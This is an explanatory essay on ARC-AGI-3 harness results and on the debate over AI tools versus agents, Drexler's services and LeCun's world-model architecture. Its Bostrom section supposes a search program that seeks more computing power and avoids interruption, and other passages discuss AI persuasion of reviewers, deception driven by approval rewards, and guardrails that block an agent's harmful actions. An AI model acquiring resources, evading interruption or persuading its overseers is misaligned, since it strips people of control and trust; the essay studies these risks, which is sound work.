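ARC Prize compared two harnesses when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

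| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the model did almost equally well however much it reasoned. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it beat the best result in the standard harness by 34 percentage points. The model should have little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so most of that gain presumably came from better handling of the history. In the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct more, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so small differences such as 98.6% against 99.9% may not mean much.

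The adapter run, which let the model remember, was also cheaper. At maximum effort, it cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. In the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. This comparison counts only actions. The run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

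Astra's notes help explain how it played. It developed its own shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position and direction and shows that it is carrying nothing. A single line held a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. Other models had done similar things, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Such notes are especially useful in the standard harness, where the model depends on what it has written down. By contrast, Opus 4.7 had noticed the effects of single keys a few months earlier but had not combined them into rules.

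By late November 2026, several models had scored close to the maximum with an adapter. The scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this must be the adapter score, since the model's standard score was 81.2%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
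| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores are within 2.5 points of one another, while the standard scores differ by more than 30 points, and Claude has the highest. A model's rank can therefore depend on the harness. ARC Prize also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Inkling 2 Small, a November model from the company Thinking Machines, at 2.6%. It doesn't name the harness for either score.

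### Harnesses that add more than memory

ARC Prize's two harnesses leave it to the model to work out how to play. Others add tools, or prescribe a method.

A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves, so it could look up an old frame without keeping every frame in its context window. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The researchers had built the harness around three other games and had seen neither of these two. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the results as evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games, but the evidence seems mixed, because this harness did carry over to one of the two.

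Another way to save space is to use subagents, which are further runs of a model, each with its own context window and a narrower job. In Arcgentica, a harness by Symbolica AI, a coordinating agent never plays the game itself. It gives tasks to subagents, which return short summaries, leaving room in its context window for the overall plan. Arcgentica solved all three games that were public at the time. But the coordinator has only the information included in the summaries. A more elaborate team also doesn't guarantee success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, a May 2026 system with six agent roles that share files, at 38.1% on the public games.

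In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues test a harness called Schema without changing the models' weights. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan inside the program before acting. On all 25 public games, it scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on the same harness.

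On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% in the official harness, 38% when it could remember its work, and 95% when the harness also gave it a method. The last score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while designing the harness. Even so, changing the harness greatly improved the model's play without changing its weights.

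Stronger models need less of this help. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the game. The designers of Schema had prescribed roughly this approach for earlier models. *ARC-AGI-3* anticipated such a shift, citing step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

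Smaller models can also perform well with a good harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents tried a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. They kept files of guesses that had held up, guesses that had failed and code worth reusing, and could read these files after their context window was cleared. The system scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributed this score to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one.

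### Is the ability in the model or in the whole system?

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The model may have been able to play the games all along, but a poor harness hid this. Or the agent may be the whole system, with the model as only one part, in which case the score measures the model and harness together.

The first reading fits the Provider Adapter results well. The adapter gave Astra no hints or extra tools. It preserved the model's own work, so the ability to discover the rules must have come from the model. The human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that the testers didn't have.

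TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues for the second reading. It points out that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which appeared in TNW's earlier coverage too, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

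That correction supports both readings to some extent. Replacing the model while keeping the type of harness added 55 points, and replacing the harness while keeping the model added another 37, so both clearly matter. How much credit the harness deserves also depends on what it does. Retained reasoning and compaction preserve the model's own work, which helps only if that work is worth keeping. Schema, by contrast, supplies a method that people worked out and wrote into the program.

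The adapter results count against one strong form of the component view, which holds that language models lack something essential for keeping track of what they have found out. If that were true, no simple program should have been able to make up for it. On these games, keeping a record and summarising it was enough, whether or not one calls that learning. The model is still a component of the agent, but the missing part was fairly ordinary software.

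ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. This is a change from April 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* announced that official scores would not use a harness at all, because people could build their own understanding of the games into one. Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-made harnesses still reflects most of that concern but allows for memory.

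Both readings assume that the scores reflect a general ability to work out unfamiliar games, but developers may also have trained their models on many similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 had raised the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2% in July 2026, but its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The question is still open for Opus 5, and two puzzles are too few to settle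 it for later models.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot untested. ARC Prize, which does not claim that Astra is AGI, warns that the games are narrow in scope and have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and the game shows when a level is complete. Many games also let the player take back a move, and none of them changes while the player thinks. The Lisbon agent has none of these advantages. Fares can rise while it compares hotels, it may be unable to reverse a payment, and it gets no signal of whether the traveller will like the trip.

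## Why do developers turn tools into agents?

A basic harness is fairly easy to write, so developers can usually turn a good question-answering system into an agent. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether developers should do this, and whether competition leaves them much choice.

### The proposal to build only tools

The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, expected a future AGI to pursue some goal with superhuman skill, and wanted to make sure the goal was good. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued that this plan was itself dangerous. Karnofsky put the probability of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design.

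Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, preferred an AI that worked like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. On his account, a tool and an agent begin in the same way, by using a set of data D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. They differ in the second step:

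- A tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and some alternatives.
- An agent carries out A.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, and so could run even an AGI as a tool. Some people objected that an AI has to act in order to gather data. He replied that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more when that would help. Others objected that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't deny this, but thought it called for security measures against reckless programmers.

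If carrying out the action is a distinct step, a developer can also add that step to a tool later. A harness does roughly this for a language model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. A planning AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check whether the protein would fold as predicted. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so the program needs some rule for choosing what to include. A rule that favours explanations people approve of would reward persuasion. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much of the same research as building a safe agent.

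He also pointed out that most software acts without human input. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix automatically, because a person's advice would take too long to get or add too little.

Yudkowsky's reply seriously weakens the idea that tools are easy to make safe, but a person who sees an obviously bad plan can still refuse it. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and finds two: killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone would reject the first. Review helps less when the fault is subtle, or when a user has stopped reading carefully because the last hundred suggestions were fine.

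### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four classes of very capable AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The last column applies them to travel.

| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Works out the cheapest way to spend three days in Lisbon |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Books the trip and stops |
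| Sovereign | Pursues broad, possibly long-range goals without waiting for commands | Manages someone's holidays for years |
| Tool | Is not designed to pursue goals | Sorts flights by price |

A sovereign needn't be powerful. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as one. People can also use one class like another. They can use an oracle like a genie by asking it for step-by-step instructions and following them, or a genie like an oracle by commanding it only to answer questions. Bostrom therefore thinks the classes differ mainly in which safety precautions suit them, and much less in what people could eventually achieve with them.

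Bostrom doubted that a very capable tool would stay passive. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, programmers can specify what counts as success and have software search for a solution. One such search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It had to do so without a capacitor, a part that engineers considered essential. The resulting circuit acted as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers. It met the criterion but presumably would not have worked away from computers. A stronger search could produce a plan with a hidden flaw that does far more damage, even if a person carries it out.

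A search program may also have to plan its own work, and the best plan it finds might include getting more computing power and avoiding interruptions. If it can carry out that plan, its designers' intention that it only display answers offers little protection. Bostrom thought it might be safer to build an agent openly, with its goals stored separately from its beliefs so that people could inspect them. Present agents can't be inspected this way, because their behaviour depends partly on habits from training that nobody can simply read from the weights.

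### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The economic one is that people are slow. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes k times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

If a person accounts for half the time a job takes and the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole job is only about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed. A firm that trades shares within microseconds can't accept that limit, so it takes people out of individual decisions.

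People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Reviewers who can no longer judge a program's suggestions add delay and errors without making the result safer.

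But a person can stay involved without approving everything. If approvals take up 5% of the time instead of half, the maximum speed-up rises from 2 times to 20 times. *Superintelligence 15* observes that checking in with an AI once a day might cause little delay, whereas approving its every choice about internal resources could be very slow. The economic argument therefore implies that companies will remove checks where waiting is expensive and mistakes do little damage, but not that they will remove all checks.

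The personal agents of 2026 fit this fairly well. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and each have their own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Dots can connect to thousands of apps and have approval controls for actions. Their advertised jobs include arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

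Dots also start some work unasked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then starts a refund request once the user approves. Another dot notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In both cases, the dot chooses the immediate task itself to serve a general aim, such as saving money. A separate feature, Wallet, completes purchases with the user's approval, and Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

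These products let the agent search without approval but require the user's approval before it spends money. Searching for a better deal takes many steps, and a wasted search does the user almost no harm. Approving a refund takes seconds, and the user can easily judge whether it makes sense.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the company had first released the agents to a smaller group partly because they need a lot of computing power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

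This is good evidence that companies want to sell agents and that many people will try them. It is weaker evidence that agents are replacing tools, because people can set up an account and hardly use it, and ChatGPT still answers ordinary questions.

### Acting in order to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to just answer. Its best performance should therefore be at least as good as a tool's, and better whenever acting helps. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

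A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If it receives tests at random temperatures, it may need a hundred or more to find the answer to within a degree. If it chooses the temperatures, it can start at 50 and keep halving the remaining range, so seven tests are enough. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

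Some skills are almost impossible to learn from randomly collected data. A robot arm that moves randomly will hardly ever grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it got and try a better one. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the human games didn't contain.

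Gwern uses "agency" very broadly, to include choices inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate and which training examples to use. A system could make all of these choices and do nothing in the outside world except display an answer, so they don't give developers a reason to let it act there. Experiments are different because someone or something has to carry them out. A tool can recommend an experiment, as Karnofsky proposed, but then every test has to wait for a person.

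Events since then have supported this argument only in part. Language models first became broadly capable by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing their own data or running experiments, so general ability needed less agency than the argument suggests. Gwern later remarked in the essay that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, and took this as a sign that a system can acquire agency without anyone designing it in.

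Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is closer to what Gwern described, because the model learns from its own attempts. ARC-AGI-3 shows why actions also matter during use, since a player can only learn what the keys do by pressing them. But a model trained by acting can still be used as a tool. So the capability argument supports letting models act during training more strongly than it supports letting them act for every customer.

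### Many services instead of one agent

This difference between training and use is central to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a collection of AI services could do everything people want from an AGI without a single agent in charge. In his example, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but each job begins with one text and ends with another, so the system doesn't need to plan beyond that job.

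The collection becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones. If people need something that no existing system can do, development services interpret the request, suggest designs, ask for clarification, and then build and test a system for the job. They then monitor the system and use feedback to improve it. The finished system doesn't need to be able to redesign itself. Driverless cars already work somewhat like this, since developers can pool the experience of many cars to improve the software for all of them.

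Drexler treats agents as one kind of product, suitable for bounded tasks, and denies that competition gives people much incentive to hand over strategic decisions. The speed-up formula offers some support for his view of strategic decisions. If a company spends a week on a decision it makes once a year, human work takes up a small share of the time, so automating the decision would save little. Gwern's best examples, such as share trading, by contrast involve thousands of quick decisions.

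The main objection is that a set of services can behave as an agent. Suppose one service turns a traveller's wishes into a plan, a second finds flights, a third pays and a fourth coordinates them. If the flight is full, the coordinator requests another flight from the second service. None of the first three pursues the whole goal, but all four together do what the Lisbon agent does. Drexler's own scheme includes services that coordinate other services.

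Drexler answers that many systems with separate tasks are structurally different from one agent and needn't pursue a single overall goal. That is true, but how close the whole system comes to being one agent depends on the coordinator's task. If the coordinator books one trip and stops, the whole is at most a bounded agent. If it has to keep a travel company profitable indefinitely, the whole is close to Bostrom's sovereign, however many parts it has. Dividing the work is still useful because people can inspect what passes between the services. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

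His forecast has been partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, and they mostly develop it separately from its use, as shown by model weights that stay fixed while people use them. But he expected broad ability to come from combining focused systems, whereas a single language model can now translate, write software and plan a trip. A developer can therefore build an agent without first combining dozens of specialised services.

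### Present arguments for tools

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* revives part of Drexler's idea as a policy proposal to combine AI components with ordinary software so that people can monitor how the parts work together. The inner workings of some components might be impossible to understand, but no component would be close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. Companies would have to avoid building single, very general models, which the leading ones are building now. This would probably require regulation, because a company that held back alone would lose customers to those that didn't.

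In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Because several theories may fit the same data, the system would keep track of its uncertainty instead of settling on one. Its training would not reward it for pleasing people or achieving results in the world, because Bengio and colleagues see such rewards as a source of deception and unwanted goals.

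Both of Gwern's arguments apply to this proposal. A Scientist AI could suggest an experiment but would have to wait for someone to run it. A user could also make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out the answer automatically.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a use for a Scientist AI that avoids some of this competition, because companies could keep their agents. The Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that probability were too high. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a similar hope in Drexler's work, that advanced AI services will already exist when someone builds a dangerous agent and will help people contain it. A guardrail's limit would have to be strict enough to stop harmful actions without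 blocking useful ones. The guardrail would also have to predict consequences well enough to judge an agent that may be very capable.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a different view of AI as a tool in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but useful products take longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories gained relatively little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where errors are dangerous.

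Narayanan and Kapoor don't require a person to approve every action. Control can also come from audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, so their position allows many kinds of agents. In this respect it differs from Karnofsky's proposal, and Gwern's point about slow reviewers is a weaker objection to it. Competition could still weaken these controls, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies also lose business when their products fail, and that governments can strengthen this incentive.

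The rapid growth of Muse is weak evidence against the forecast of slow adoption, because people can open an account in minutes and the forecast mainly concerns consequential work. A better test would be how many people and companies let agents spend substantial sums or sign contracts without asking first.

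## Could today's models be the senses of a future agent?

The debate about tools and agents mostly assumes that a model becomes an agent once somebody lets it act. People who see models as components doubt this. They often compare today's models to eyes and ears, or to the part of the brain that handles speech, because an agent needs these parts but none of them could ever be an agent alone. Several proposals share this comparison but differ considerably in their details.

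On this view, present models turn raw signals or text into useful representations, while goals, planning and choice would have to come from other parts that nobody has built yet. A representation is the set of numbers a network computes from its input. Two photographs of the same street, one taken at noon and one at dusk, differ in almost every pixel, but a good representation gives them similar numbers because they show the same place.

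Engineers already use some networks as the senses of larger ones. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes the autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input through a narrow layer, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. After training, engineers discard the decoder and put the encoder at the front of a larger network, which receives the encoder's output instead of raw data. Sublime sees a drawback in that the encoder doesn't change after this training, so the larger network never receives the details the encoder learned to drop, even if a later task depends on them.

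Hardly anyone disputes that models produce useful representations. The dispute is over whether goals, planning and choice have to come from somewhere else.

### LeCun's six modules

The best-known plan for such an agent comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the agent into six modules:

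- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts which states would follow from a series of actions.
- The cost module gives every state a number for how bad it is. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage or a low battery. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
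- The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
- The short-term memory stores real and predicted states with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun's central example of common sense is a driver who slows down before a bend without first having to skid. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds snow, which a teenager may never have driven on but knows to be slippery. In LeCun's design, the decision would go roughly like this (the costs are made up):

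1. Perception turns the camera images into a state s[0]. The car is doing 80 km/h, there is snow, and the bend is three seconds away. The positions of the leaves on the trees don't matter, so perception leaves them out.
2. The actor proposes three actions, a[0], a[1] and a[2], which all keep the speed constant.
3. The world model predicts each state from the one before, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The car reaches the bend, slides, and ends up in a ditch.
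4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + C(s[3]). Here that might be 0 + 4 + 20 = 24.
5. The actor looks for something cheaper. Braking early loses a little time, at a cost of 1 per step, for a total of 3.
6. The actor sends only the first action, a touch on the brake, to the car. Then the whole cycle starts again with new images.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, and the critic later trains on them.

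In step 5, the actor can calculate how to improve its actions instead of guessing. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means the program can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. Control engineers have used predictive models in a similar way since the 1950s, but engineers built those models, whereas LeCun's agent would learn its world model and much of its cost from experience.

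This kind of planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one thing at a time. LeCun therefore adds a shortcut. Once the agent has planned its way round enough snowy bends, it trains a simpler network, called a policy, to choose an action directly from the state, much as an experienced driver brakes without thinking.

The intrinsic cost would define the agent's basic drives, and LeCun wants to keep it fixed so that the agent can't gradually learn to prefer bad behaviour. The configurator would set the weight of each drive at any given moment and break big tasks into subgoals. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, and the paper doesn't specify how it would find the subgoals. That is a large gap, since choosing subgoals is much of what people mean by planning.

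### Where a language model would fit

LeCun's paper doesn't assign language models to any of its six modules, but one network could plausibly do some of the work of four of them, which would make "senses" too narrow a description. Perception looks like the most natural fit, since LeCun compares that module to the sensory areas of the brain, and a model can describe an email or a photograph. A model that answers straight away resembles the quick policy. A model that predicts what will happen to a traveller with a 40-minute connection is working as a world model, though in words. Turning "somewhere warm in early March" into an ordered list of things to do is close to the configurator's job.

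LeCun also raises an objection that applies even to perception. A language model can assign probabilities because its tokens come from a fixed list, but no such list exists for the next frame of a video. In an interview with Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he describes a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall once the person lets go, but nobody can predict the direction, let alone every pixel. LeCun spent about ten years training systems to predict video at the pixel level and considers those years a failure.

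His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns one stretch of video, x, into a representation s(x), and the next stretch, y, into s(y). A predictor estimates s(y) from s(x), and training reduces the prediction error. Because the system doesn't have to reconstruct the video, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the direction in which the pen falls, and keep the fact that it falls. Giving every input the same representation would make the predictions perfect but useless, so training also penalises representations that are too similar to one another.

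The most detailed version of the component view treats today's language models more like an agent's ears and mouth than its eyes. LeCun told Gamble that language would be "an interface to a system that thinks".

### Does text carry too little information?

LeCun also argues that text alone can't teach a machine what it needs to know. His calculation compares a language model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, which is 57.6 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each fibre carries one byte per second. For two eyes, that gives

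57,600,000 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The text used to train a large language model also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun says a person would need 400,000 years to read it, which is about right. At six bytes per word, counting the space, it is about 17 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would finish in about 380,000 years.

In four years, a child therefore takes in about as much data through the eyes as a model gets from more text than anyone could ever read. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the argument under a headline claiming that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT, but the arithmetic doesn't give the child a clear lead in bytes.

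Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Under LeCun's assumptions, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from them. The eye compresses its signal, since over 100 million receptors feed those million fibres, but the signal still changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind receive none of this data, yet they learn to talk, reason and plan. This shows that the size of the visual stream can't be what matters most, though it doesn't show that text would be enough, because these children still have touch, hearing and a body to move around with.

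LeCun's argument about content seems stronger to us than the one about quantity. Much of what people know about the physical world, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, hardly appears in writing because nobody needs to write it down. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, and LeCun thinks this is because they already know how objects move. But developers now train many models on images and sound too. The argument about text has little force against those models, though LeCun's doubt that predicting tokens is a good way to learn from video still applies.

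### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta to test his ideas at a new company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. It raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to IBM. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan.

The forecasting service FutureSearch reports that by mid-November 2026 AMI had announced no products, models or benchmark results, and that its leaders didn't expect to have anything to sell for about five years. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of publicly beating leading language-model systems on a widely recognised test before 2028. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has called world models and language models complementary, a much milder position than LeCun's view that language models will never lead to human-level intelligence.

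AMI's researchers have published papers, though, including one in which they built part of the 2022 design. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. LeCun is one of the five authors, and French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that all five list AMI as an employer or affiliation, while earlier papers by AMI staff mostly did not list it.

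In one of the paper's tests, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant has to cross a maze. The system receives images of the maze and a picture of the goal. The top level plans a rough route and passes the first state on that route to the level below as a subgoal. That level does the same, and the bottom level works out how to move the legs. The system succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but only 63% with four.

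The researchers also examined what information each level kept. At higher levels, the positions of the legs became hard to recover, while the ant's position in the maze stayed clear. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body moves a short way, so their positions are hard to predict over long stretches. Training led the higher levels to drop them without anyone programming this. LeCun had hoped a JEPA would treat unpredictable detail this way. But the levels dropped little in tasks that involved moving objects around, where fast and slow changes were less distinct.

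The ant needed both the abstraction and the stages to do as well as it did in the maze. When all three levels shared the same representation, the system did only a little better than half as well. A three-level system that judged its plans in the top level's abstract terms but didn't split the journey into stages succeeded 22% of the time.

These are small worlds with a fixed camera, and H-JEPA was compared only with other systems of the same family, so the results don't show how it would do against a language model. The three-level version did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were so short that it could train on only 58% of the data. Zhang and colleagues also used video of real robots, but they tested those plans offline, without moving a robot.

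H-JEPA shows that a hierarchical JEPA can be built and trained, which LeCun left as an open question in 2022. It has perception, a world model and an actor. But it receives its goal from outside as a picture, its cost function is just the distance from that picture, and it has no configurator. A picture can't specify a goal like a trip to Lisbon for less than 600 euros, so a system like this would need another part to turn that goal into a target. A language model is an obvious candidate, and may be what LeBrun has in mind.

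### Intuition for a search over programs

François Chollet of ARC Prize has proposed a different division of labour. He thinks deep learning is good at intuition, meaning quick judgments about what looks familiar or promising, but isn't a reliable way to find exact rules from a few examples. A program can express such a rule, and a search can find the program by trying candidates until one fits all the examples.

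The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 100 building blocks, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible six-step programs. If a trained network can pick out the five most promising blocks at each step, only 5⁶, or 15,625, remain. The method can tolerate frequent wrong suggestions from the network because the search checks each remaining program against the examples. Chollet co-founded a laboratory called Ndea in 2025 to work on this approach.

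Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried a simple form of it in June 2024 on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle. Ordinary software ran them, compared their output with the puzzle's solved examples and selected the best. The system scored about 50% on public puzzles, far more than GPT-4o scored by answering directly. GPT-4o was fully a component in this system, since it produced guesses and the software selected among them.

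Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different set of these puzzles without anyone building a program search around it. Chollet guessed that o3 was itself searching, by trying out solutions written in ordinary language in its private reasoning. If he was right, the combination he had asked for worked, but with the search inside the model. The pattern repeated on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra produced much of Schema's method by itself.

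### Language and thought

People who compare models to the brain's language areas can draw on *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, a paper by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. It separates formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world. For example, choosing "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are missing" takes formal competence, while realising that keys locked inside the cabinet can't be used to open it takes functional competence.

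In people, formal and functional competence are separable. Some patients lose almost all their language after a stroke and can still do arithmetic or play chess. In brain scans, the language areas respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to sums or logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy.

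Mahowald and colleagues allow for two ways a machine could separate language from thought. Engineers could build separate modules, or separate parts could form inside one network during training. A network that learned arithmetic and sentence writing in different sets of connections would have this separation without a module designed for either. The findings about the brain therefore support a division between language and thought, but they don't establish whether engineers have to design it in.

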